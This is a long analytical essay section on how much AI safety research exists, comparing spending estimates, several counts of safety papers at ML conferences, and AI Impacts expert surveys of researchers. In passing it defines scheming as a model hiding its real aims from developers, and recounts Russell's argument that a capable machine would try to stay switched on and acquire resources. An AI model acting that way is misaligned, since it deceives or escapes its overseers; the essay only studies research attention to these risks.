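McAleese's headcount allows a rough estimate of spending on AI safety outside the companies. McAleese listed 1,093 full-time equivalents in 2025, of whom 90 were in the technical safety teams of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Philanthropists, governments and universities pay for most of the remaining 1,000 or so. At an assumed $250,000 each per year, including salary, office space and computing, the total would be about $250 million. This estimate includes advocacy groups as well as researchers, and it would miss any large computing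 budget that a government gives to a small institute.

At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends $250 million on research and development in less than five days. Even if spending on outside safety work is four times the estimate, Anthropic would spend as much in less than three weeks.

But much of the money for safety may be inside the companies. If Anthropic spent the same share of its money on safety research as it does of its compute, 6 percent of $9.74 billion would be about $580 million in half a year, more than twice the estimated yearly cost of the whole field outside the companies. McAleese counted only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, so that would be over $14 million each for six months. The company may count far more people and projects as safety work than McAleese did. The share of compute used for safety is also a poor guide to how Anthropic divides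 the rest of its budget, and the company has grown since the 2025 count.

Money inside a company is also less secure than a grant. Managers can move it to a product, as OpenAI's team found with its chips, and competition gives them a reason to. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

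## What share of AI papers is about safety

Published estimates of the share of AI papers about safety run from 2 to 12 percent. The lowest covers all AI articles, including the many in which doctors or engineers apply existing methods to their own problems, and it stops at 2023. The highest covers a few leading conferences in 2025 and counts papers that mention certain words, from "jailbreak" to "fake news". At the main AI conferences, about 6 percent of the papers accepted in 2025 were about AI safety in the narrow sense, compared with 1 percent in 2022. At the first two of these conferences held in 2026, the share was 8 percent.

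Papers are easier to count than people or computing power, because conferences publish lists of everything they accept. Deciding which papers are about safety is harder. Reading 50,000 of them would take too long, so researchers use software to classify them from their titles and abstracts, and the results depend heavily on the instructions they give it.

### Four counts

The 2 percent figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and the yearly number rose by 312 percent. But AI research as a whole grew too, and safety still made up only about 2 percent of it. Safety articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for all AI articles.

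ETO's count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, drawn from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including journal articles, conference papers and preprints. ETO defines AI safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This broad definition covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment. It excludes most research on privacy and most policy research. It also usually excludes research agendas, so even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical programme, might not qualify.

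An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also found 2 percent, for 2017 to 2022. Some prominent clusters of safety articles it listed covered data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data), fairness, explainable models, gender bias, and ways to detect inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. None of these is mainly about losing control of AI. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the figure and mentioned the broad definition. Quoting the 2 percent without that definition makes the share of research on AI safety in the narrow sense look larger than it was.

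The second count comes from a public tracker described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The tracker covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 on, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A DeepSeek language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: safety; reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as safety. The number grew from nine in 2019, or 0.3 percent of the papers accepted that year, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3 percent. The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent.

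Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Besides the three in the tracker, they included AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language and three on ethics and society. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they chose a narrow definition of safety because leading AI companies use one in their safety policies. By their count, the number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent each year, and safety papers overtook them in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers (6.0 percent).

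That lead of 69 papers depends on how Silva and Oduro separated safety from ethics. They classed papers on methods for protecting personal data as ethics, and these privacy papers make up more than a fifth of the ethics total. If they had put privacy in its own class, safety would have led ethics by more than 300 papers.

The highest figures come from Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*. They wanted to show that AI researchers overlook addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills among people who rely on them. For comparison, they counted safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They found about 600 in 2022, or 9 percent, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12 percent. Their keywords included "harm", "risk" and "threat", as well as words for toxic language, fairness,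 misinformation, crime and many other topics.

| | Papers covered | Years | Meaning of safety | Sorting method | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Roughly 2 million AI articles of all kinds | 2018–2023 | Broad, with robustness, explainability and bias | Classifier trained on articles that staff sorted by hand | 2% over the whole period |
| The tracker | 55,794 papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | Narrow | Language model | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
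| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | Language model, in two stages | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Three main AI conferences and those on language, about 18,000 papers in 2025 | 2022–2025 | Broad, with toxicity, fairness and misinformation | Keywords | About 9% in 2022, about 12% in 2025 |

### Why a broad definition gives the lowest share

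ETO counts many kinds of research that the tracker leaves out, so its share should be higher. Its 2 percent is an average for 2018 to 2023, which ends just before the steepest growth. The tracker's pooled figures for 2019 to 2023 give 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9 percent. Silva and Oduro's figures for 2020 to 2023 give 320 out of 34,617, also 0.9 percent. Over roughly the same years, then, the broad definition gives about twice the share that the narrow one does.

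ETO has since added 2024 and dropped 2018. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO also lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, 25 percent of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be about 3 percent. Some of the increase may come from improvements ETO has made to its database.

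But 3 percent is still far below the 9 percent that Chalkidis and Søgaard found for 2022 with another broad definition. Most of the difference comes from the denominator, because ETO divides by more than 30 times as many papers as the tracker does. ETO has about as many safety articles (56,000) as the tracker has papers on all subjects. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 of the AI articles from 2019 to 2024 are about medicine. A typical one might describe training an existing type of model to find tumours on scans, which would give researchers little reason to study how AI goes wrong in general.

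Conference papers are mostly about AI methods, and a much larger share of them concern safety in the broad sense than of AI papers overall. Silva and Oduro found that papers on fairness and discrimination alone make up 2.6 percent of those at the ten conferences they studied, which is more than ETO found for all of safety in its first two editions.

ETO's denominator also gives more weight to China. In the newer data, about 1.5 percent of AI articles with Chinese authors are about safety, compared with 4.5 percent of those with American authors. China also produces far more AI articles, which helps explain why the world average is so low. The Chinese figures omit articles published only in Chinese, so they may not describe Chinese research as a whole.

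ETO's denominator is better for measuring how much of all scientific work with AI deals with safety. The conferences seem a fairer test of whether AI researchers neglect safety, because the people who publish there develop the methods that everyone else uses. Their main disadvantage is that much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the tracker's builders call an important limitation of their own count.

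### How much of the growth is real?

About 12 percent of papers at the main conferences in 2025 were about safety under the broad definition, and about 6 percent under the narrow one. In 2022 the shares were 9 percent and 1 percent. The broad share grew by about a third in three years, while the narrow share grew about sixfold.

Part of the sixfold growth came from researchers' shift to generative AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that papers on generative AI rose from about 15 percent of the total in 2022 to about 50 percent in 2025. If narrow safety research had only kept pace, its share would have risen from 1 percent to a little over 3 percent. It reached 6 percent, so by this rough calculation safety also became about twice as common a topic in generative AI research.

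The rules for sorting papers make this shift look bigger. Silva and Oduro count an attack on an image-recognition model as reliability research and an attack on a large language model as safety research. A researcher who tricked image classifiers into mistaking one object for another in 2020, and chatbots into breaking their rules in 2025, would count as having moved into AI safety while doing much the same kind of work. The rule is sensible, since a chatbot that anyone can trick into giving dangerous advice is a different problem from a mislabelled photograph. But it means the growth in safety papers overstates how many researchers changed their minds about what matters.

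A fifth count gives a share close to Silva and Oduro's, though the two counts have little in common. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, first with keywords and then with a language model, and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled 2,874 of these, or 2.8 percent of all the papers, as purely about safety. Silva and Oduro's safety papers make up 3.1 percent of their total over the same six years.

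The two counts mostly cover different papers. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's own model had classed only 27 percent of them as safety, 31 percent as reliability research and 32 percent as general machine learning. Papers often fell outside its safety class because they used safety terms in another sense. The totals were close partly by luck. Roytburg and Miller used a wider definition, but they excluded any paper that also matched an ethics keyword, and they had no papers from ICML or NeurIPS for 2025, the biggest year so far.

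### How reliable is the sorting?

Chalkidis and Søgaard's figures are the least certain. Their published keyword list includes "risk", "nuclear", "dependence" and "representation", which are also ordinary technical terms in machine learning. "Empirical risk", for example, is a model's average error on its training data. They replaced some general words with more specific phrases when they searched the conference papers, but there were too many results to check by hand. They say they care more about the trend than the precise numbers, and the 12 percent is best read as a rough figure.

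ETO's *Documentation* describes a test of its classifier against human judgement. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. On test articles, 73 percent of those the classifier picked out were about safety, and it found 80 percent of all the safety articles. The number it wrongly included was therefore close to the number it missed. If the same rates hold for the 45,000 articles, the true total would be about 41,000.

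That correction assumes the classifier does as well on all AI research as it did on the test articles, some of which ETO had gathered from conferences and workshops with a known interest in safety. Only 2 percent of articles count as safety research, so if the classifier wrongly picked one in a hundred of the articles on other subjects, about half of its safety articles would be mistakes. Human readers also disagreed with each other. When other Georgetown researchers marked 256 of the articles a second time, they agreed with the first reader on 75 percent.

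Silva and Oduro checked their count more thoroughly than anyone else who counted conference papers. Their model first screened all the papers and kept any that might be about safety or ethics. It then reread the 3,172 possible safety papers and confirmed that safety was a main goal of 2,182. To check these results, they had a second model, Google's Gemma, repeat both steps on a sample. They measured the two models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

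Kappa was very high for the first step, at 0.89, but only 0.46 for the second. The two models agreed on 85 percent of papers in the second step, but since most papers passed, they would often have agreed by chance. Another measure, which works better when results are lopsided, was 0.79. The uncertainty still matters because the second step removed nearly a third of the possible safety papers. Without that step, safety's share in 2025 would have been about 8 percent instead of 6.4 percent.

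One of the two authors then reviewed the 131 labels on which the two models differed and agreed with the study's model on 96. In the first step, however, the author agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the study's model had kept a paper that it should have dropped, such as one about bias in the purely statistical sense. Silva and Oduro preferred this kind of error in the first step because the second step could still remove a wrongly kept paper. But only one person did the check, and it could not catch papers that both models got wrong.

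The tracker puts the safety share at 1.5, 4.2 and 6.1 percent for 2023, 2024 and 2025, close to Silva and Oduro's 1.5, 4.0 and 6.4 percent. The two counts aren't fully independent, because both teams used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, and most of the papers are the same. If DeepSeek's models misclassify what counts as AI safety, both counts will include the same error. The tracker's builders publish the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check those classifications one at a time.

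### What the safety papers study

Both narrow counts sort their safety papers by topic, giving each paper one main topic.

| Topic | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | The tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
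| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| Other topics | 209 | 166 |
| Total | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers and 60 percent of the tracker's. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and alignment training means training a model to behave as people intend.

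The mix of safety topics has changed as the field has grown. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted were about understanding models. By 2025 that had fallen to a third, and 60 percent were about attacking models, defending them, restricting what they do or testing them for dangers. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6 percent of safety papers to 0.6 percent. But the number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Their share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282.

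Silva and Oduro's most striking result is that only 28 of the papers they collected cover scheming, control, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. That is 1.3 percent of safety papers and about one in 2,500 of all the papers in their collection. Scheming is when a model hides its real aims from its developers. Control research looks for ways to prevent damage even if a model is trying to cause it. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network, and research on biological risk deals with AI's possible role in making pathogens. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks the field uses to make its case to the public are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output".

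The tracker has 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3 percent of its safety papers. One reason the figure is this high is that the tracker includes 2026, when 43 percent of these papers came out. Its builders say that scheming and dangerous-capability tests started from almost nothing, so a later count should include more of both.

The extra year probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the four topics made up 1.3 percent of the tracker's safety papers before 2026, the same share as in Silva and Oduro's data, they would account for about 17 papers from those years. The other 84 would all be from 2026 and make up more than 8 percent of that year's safety papers. A jump that large in one year is possible but seems unlikely.

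The difference between the lists of topics matters more. Of the 73 additional papers in the tracker, 44 are about dangerous-capability tests. Silva and Oduro gave their model two more topics for papers that test AI systems, harm and trustworthiness evaluations, which received 91 papers, and auditing, which received 13. The tracker has neither topic, so its model may have put a paper that tests a chatbot for several kinds of harm under dangerous capabilities because no other topic fit better.

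The difference doesn't come from Silva and Oduro's decision to leave out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new tests of AI systems often appear. The tracker's builders must have left out nearly the same papers, because their totals for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are identical to Silva and Oduro's in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper in 2024.

### Are 28 papers a fair measure of work on catastrophic risk?

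These figures are a fair measure of how many conference papers have one of those four topics as their main subject, but they greatly understate the amount of research that might prevent a catastrophe.

The topic lists include both dangers, such as scheming, and methods, such as interpretability. A researcher might use interpretability to catch a model scheming, but the sorting model had to assign the paper one main topic. If it chose interpretability, the paper isn't among the 28. Silva and Oduro found good agreement between their two models on broad groups of topics, with a kappa of 0.83, but they don't report agreement on single topics. Sorting a few papers differently would change a total of 28 quite a lot.

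Several other topics make most sense as preparation for very capable AI. Scalable oversight, for example, is about how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer check themselves. If we add it to the four topics, along with agent foundations, monitoring, forecasting and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them), the total rises to 205 papers, or 9 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. The same topics account for 358 papers in the tracker, or 15 percent.

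Including interpretability makes a far bigger difference, bringing both counts to 44 percent. Many people in AI safety study interpretability because they hope to discover a model's real goals. But Silva and Oduro's rules count any interpretability paper that gives general insight into how models work, even toy models, and some of those papers surely have nothing to do with catastrophe. Red-teaming has the same problem, because the attack in a paper might get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent or only to swear.

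The tracker's builders considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because language models did this badly and even people's judgements could be contradictory. So nobody has a good count of the papers relevant to existential risk, and they could make up anywhere from a few percent of safety papers to nearly half.

I think the middle range of 9 to 15 percent is the most useful estimate, because it includes the topics that are hard to explain without a concern about very capable AI and leaves out those that researchers might pursue for many other reasons. This amounts to three to six of every thousand papers at the conferences, which is still very few, though several times the estimate from the four topics alone.

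Conference papers may also be an especially poor guide to this kind of work. The companies with the most capable models run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and usually report the results themselves, if at all. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body and doesn't need conference papers to justify its existence. Researchers who study biological risk also have a good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. We can therefore infer very little about how many people work on the problem from a count of one paper in six years, or three in eight.

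### Who writes the new papers

The tracker's builders also looked for links between the safety papers and organisations that specialise in AI safety. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked every match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had such a link. Researchers at Google DeepMind appear on 107 papers, those at OpenAI on 74 and those at Anthropic on 51. If each paper is counted only for the organisation that led it, the training programme MATS comes first with 48.

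In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to the listed organisations. In 2026, 150 (16 percent) of the 954 safety papers that the builders could retrieve had one. People without any such link therefore wrote about 85 percent of the additional papers. According to the figures in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, about a third of the safety papers before 2026 had a link, so the specialists' share has roughly halved. Its description of that share as "slightly shrinking" therefore seems too mild.

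The builders estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Including these would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent. A more serious problem is that they wrote the list of organisations themselves, and such a list can quickly go out of date in a field with so many new groups. But the list would have to omit most of the field to change the result.

Philanthropic funding for this work is much more concentrated. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Most of the new safety papers evidently don't depend on either funder, and presumably come from people with university posts, company jobs or government grants.

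This supports the researcher in Berkeley who told McAleese that counting people at safety organisations would miss many academics. But many of these academics may contribute only occasionally. In their collection of papers, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had written purely about safety, on their wide definition, and only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper. Some of the other 8,401 were probably students who had just published their first paper and would write more. Others may have written a single paper about jailbreaks when the topic was popular.

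## The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2023

In October 2023, 70 percent of AI researchers who answered a survey question about AI safety research said society should give it more priority. In the same year, about 1.5 percent of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were about safety in the narrow sense. Whether the 70 percent proves that the field takes safety seriously, as people often claim, depends on what respondents understood by "safety" and "more".

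The figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, began this series of surveys in 2016. Its co-founder Katja Grace has led the survey four times, according to the organisation's *FAQ*. Most of the questions are about forecasts, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry or write a bestseller, and a smaller group is about risk and safety.

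### The question about priority

In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents first read a definition of AI safety research as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. They then rated how much society should prioritise it "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", on a scale from "much less" to "much more".

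The definition came with four examples:

- making machine learning easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Only the work on existential risk is clearly AI safety in the narrow sense, and the policy example isn't obviously about risk at all.

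In 2023, some respondents saw a fifth example, on finding and reducing bias in AI models, a topic that usually falls under AI ethics. It made no detectable difference to the answers, so Grace and colleagues combined the two groups. Perhaps respondents were already thinking of safety in the broad sense or skimmed the examples. Either way, the 70 percent figure measures support for reducing the risks of AI in general, and it doesn't show how much of that support is for work on the risk of losing control of AI.

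| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Much less priority | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| More or much more | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The 2016 and 2022 answers come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the 2023 answers from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One 2016 figure differs between reports, but too slightly to matter. AI Impacts gives 49 percent, while the original report on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), gives 48 percent in its text and 47 percent in its table.

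Nearly all the growth was in "much more", which rose from 14 to 33 percent between 2016 and 2022, while "about the same" fell from 38 to 20 percent. This growth came before ChatGPT, which was released three months after the 2022 survey closed in August. Baobao Zhang and colleagues had already found 68 percent support for more safety research in a separate survey in 2019. In the AI Impacts surveys, support rose by only one point between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, which is within the sampling error. During that time, chatbots became widely known to the public, two open letters warned of the dangers of AI, and several governments started work on regulation.

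### Important, but not worth working on yet

The surveys also asked about a safety problem described in a short argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and the author of a leading AI textbook. Russell imagines a machine that is very good at making decisions that score highly on a utility function, a formula for rating outcomes. He argues that people can't write down everything they value, so the formula will probably leave something out. The machine will also try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

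The danger arises because optimising a formula that includes only some of the world's variables will often push the others to extreme values, since nothing in the formula prevents it. A machine told to minimise a hospital's waiting times, for example, might turn most of the patients away. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
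| At least a moderately important problem | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

In 2016, 70 percent of respondents thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, and 63 percent thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. These add up to 133 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 33 percent must have held both views.

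These answers are consistent. Respondents could call any number of problems important, but to judge the value of working on this one, they had to compare it with everything else in AI. They also had to judge its value "today". In 2016, respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. A researcher who believed that could reasonably think the problem was serious and still leave it until there were systems to test solutions on. In 80,000 Hours' terms, the problem would score high on importance and low on tractability.

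Distance alone can't explain why researchers thought the problem less valuable to work on, because their opinions did not change in step with their forecasts. From 2016 to 2022, the expected date moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, yet the share who held this view fell by 23 points. From 2022 to 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the share fell by 10 points. Language models may also have mattered by giving researchers something to experiment on, since anyone can observe these models responding to an instruction in ways the user didn't intend.

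By 2023 opinion was evenly split, with 31 percent saying Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems and 30 percent saying it was less valuable. Only 13 percent put it among the most important problems in the field, down from 21 percent a year earlier. The question about importance comes closest of any in the series to measuring whether respondents see safety as a core problem, though they could also have rated several other problems among the most important.

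### Extremely bad outcomes and extinction

The most widely reported result, that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, comes from a question that mentions extinction only as an example. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

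The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in all three surveys, but respondents disagreed a lot. In 2022, a quarter of them answered zero and 48 percent answered at least 10 percent. In 2023, the share answering at least 10 percent fell to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

"Extremely bad" could mean many things short of extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts started asking about extinction directly, using different versions of the question for different respondents. In 2023, 1,321 people estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Another 655 people answered the same question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5 percent, with a mean of 14.4 percent.

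A third version asked about extinction caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But the 661 people who got this version gave higher answers, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent.

The same thing happened in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be noise or a known tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so a few answers could shift it from one to the other. Noise was a reasonable guess in 2022, when each version of the question had about 150 answers, but it is a poor explanation for 2023, when the gap between the means was about 2.7 times its standard error. Apparently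 researchers find extinction more likely when the question gives them a cause to picture.

The five-outcome question has the opposite problem. Its mean of 9 percent for all extremely bad outcomes is lower than any of the means for extinction alone. Respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, two of them good, which probably left less for the worst one.

Other people's answers have varied much more with how the question was asked. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training in numbers might protect them from the largest of these effects. Still, the 5 percent is weak evidence about the size of the risk.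 It is better evidence that most respondents would not call the risk negligible, since more than half gave at least 5 percent whichever way AI Impacts asked.

### The criticisms

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He said the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from urgent existing problems.

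Dietterich is right that the assumption is contentious, but it doesn't explain the high numbers, because the questions directly about extinction leave it out and got higher mean answers than the question that includes it. Van Erven's complaint about the missing mechanism is also fair, but the only version with a cause, though a vague one, got the highest answers. A more specific survey might therefore have produced more alarming headlines.

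Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The 2023 survey also covered nearer dangers. Respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For the spread of false information, 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme", as did 73 percent for rulers using AI to control their populations and 71 percent for worsening inequality. No scenario got less than 30 percent. Respondents could worry about all 11, so these figures can't show what worries them most. Researchers at University College London tried to find that out with an open-ended question.

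Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. This seems the strongest criticism of the extinction figures, and Grace and colleagues largely concede it. They write that, as far as they know, their participants have no unusual skill at forecasting, and that the answers vary so widely that many must be far from the truth.

Other critics pointed to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from effective altruist organisations. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey. Grace told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but that she had also written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. A funder's interests can affect which questions a survey includes, but they are less likely to explain the answers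 to the priority question, where respondents could just as easily have chosen "less".

### Who answered

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the people who replied to the survey were more junior or keener to make their voices heard. She had ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for more work. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

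The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, AI Impacts added ICLR, two general AI conferences and a journal, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. It offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment increased the number of replies. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but it linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more. The 2022 invitation had carried several logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the 2022 survey, said in the forum thread *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that there was no good way to find out whether the logos had biased who replied.

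Mitchell was partly right about who replies. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who didn't, and estimated that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average. But the highly cited researchers who did respond gave much the same answers as everyone else. According to AI Impacts, 59 percent of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Among people with more than 20 years in their field, the figure was 48 percent, so experience may make some difference.

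Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. But company researchers were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average, which is awkward because they build the most capable systems.

None of these checks can rule out that people who care about safety were more willing to answer. But the bias would have to be large to erase the majority for more safety research. With a response rate of 15 percent, fewer than about 46 percent of nonrespondents would have to agree, compared with 70 percent of respondents. Only a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

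Researchers at the ethics conferences might well have given lower probabilities of extinction. It is harder to guess how they would have answered the priority question, because it defined safety broadly enough to include much of their own work.

### What "more" leaves out

The priority question asked only whether safety research should get more or less priority than it was getting, but some readers have taken it to mean much more. TIME's *Katja Grace* reports that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but 22 percent wanted its priority to stay about the same and 8 percent wanted less. Munn, a commenter on the EA Forum, took the 69 percent who wanted more in 2022 as a sign that safety research probably is important. It may be, but someone could also want more priority for a subject they consider minor if they think it gets almost none.

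The question is about what society should do, so a computer vision specialist can answer "much more" and mean that governments should fund safety research, or that other people should do it, without considering any change to her own work. AI Impacts did not ask what respondents worked on in a way that would separate safety researchers from the rest, or whether the others would be willing to switch to safety research.

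Respondents also didn't have to say what should get less. More safety research would take people, money and chips from other work, perhaps capability research, perhaps medicine or roads. Support might well be lower if the question included that tradeoff. When respondents had to compare Russell's problem with other problems in AI, only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on. The comparison doesn't explain all of the drop from 70 to 31 percent, because Russell's problem is also much narrower than "AI safety research". Most respondents also didn't want to slow AI down for the sake of safety. Asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower, 38 percent faster and 27 percent the current speed.

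The biggest difficulty is the phrase about how much society "currently" prioritises safety. AI Impacts gave no figure for this, so respondents had to supply their own. Suppose one researcher believes that 1 percent of AI research is about safety and wants 3 percent, while another believes it is 10 percent and wants 5. The first would answer "more" and the second "less", although the second wants a larger share for safety. Safety research also grew between 2016 and 2023, so a respondent who said "more" in both years would have been asking for a higher level the second time.

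### How much AI researchers know about safety

People who have barely heard of safety research can hardly judge how much of it there is, so it would help to know how familiar respondents are with it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people, mostly academics, about their familiarity with safety concepts. Most of the 1,090 people Field invited had published at NeurIPS. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem, or had heard of it but knew nothing more. That share was 58 percent for scalable oversight and 63 percent for instrumental convergence.

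Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. In Field's survey, 21 percent of respondents knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it.

Asking about vocabulary probably makes researchers look more ignorant of safety than they are, since people can know an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and Russell's argument includes it too. Forty-three percent were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard term in machine learning.

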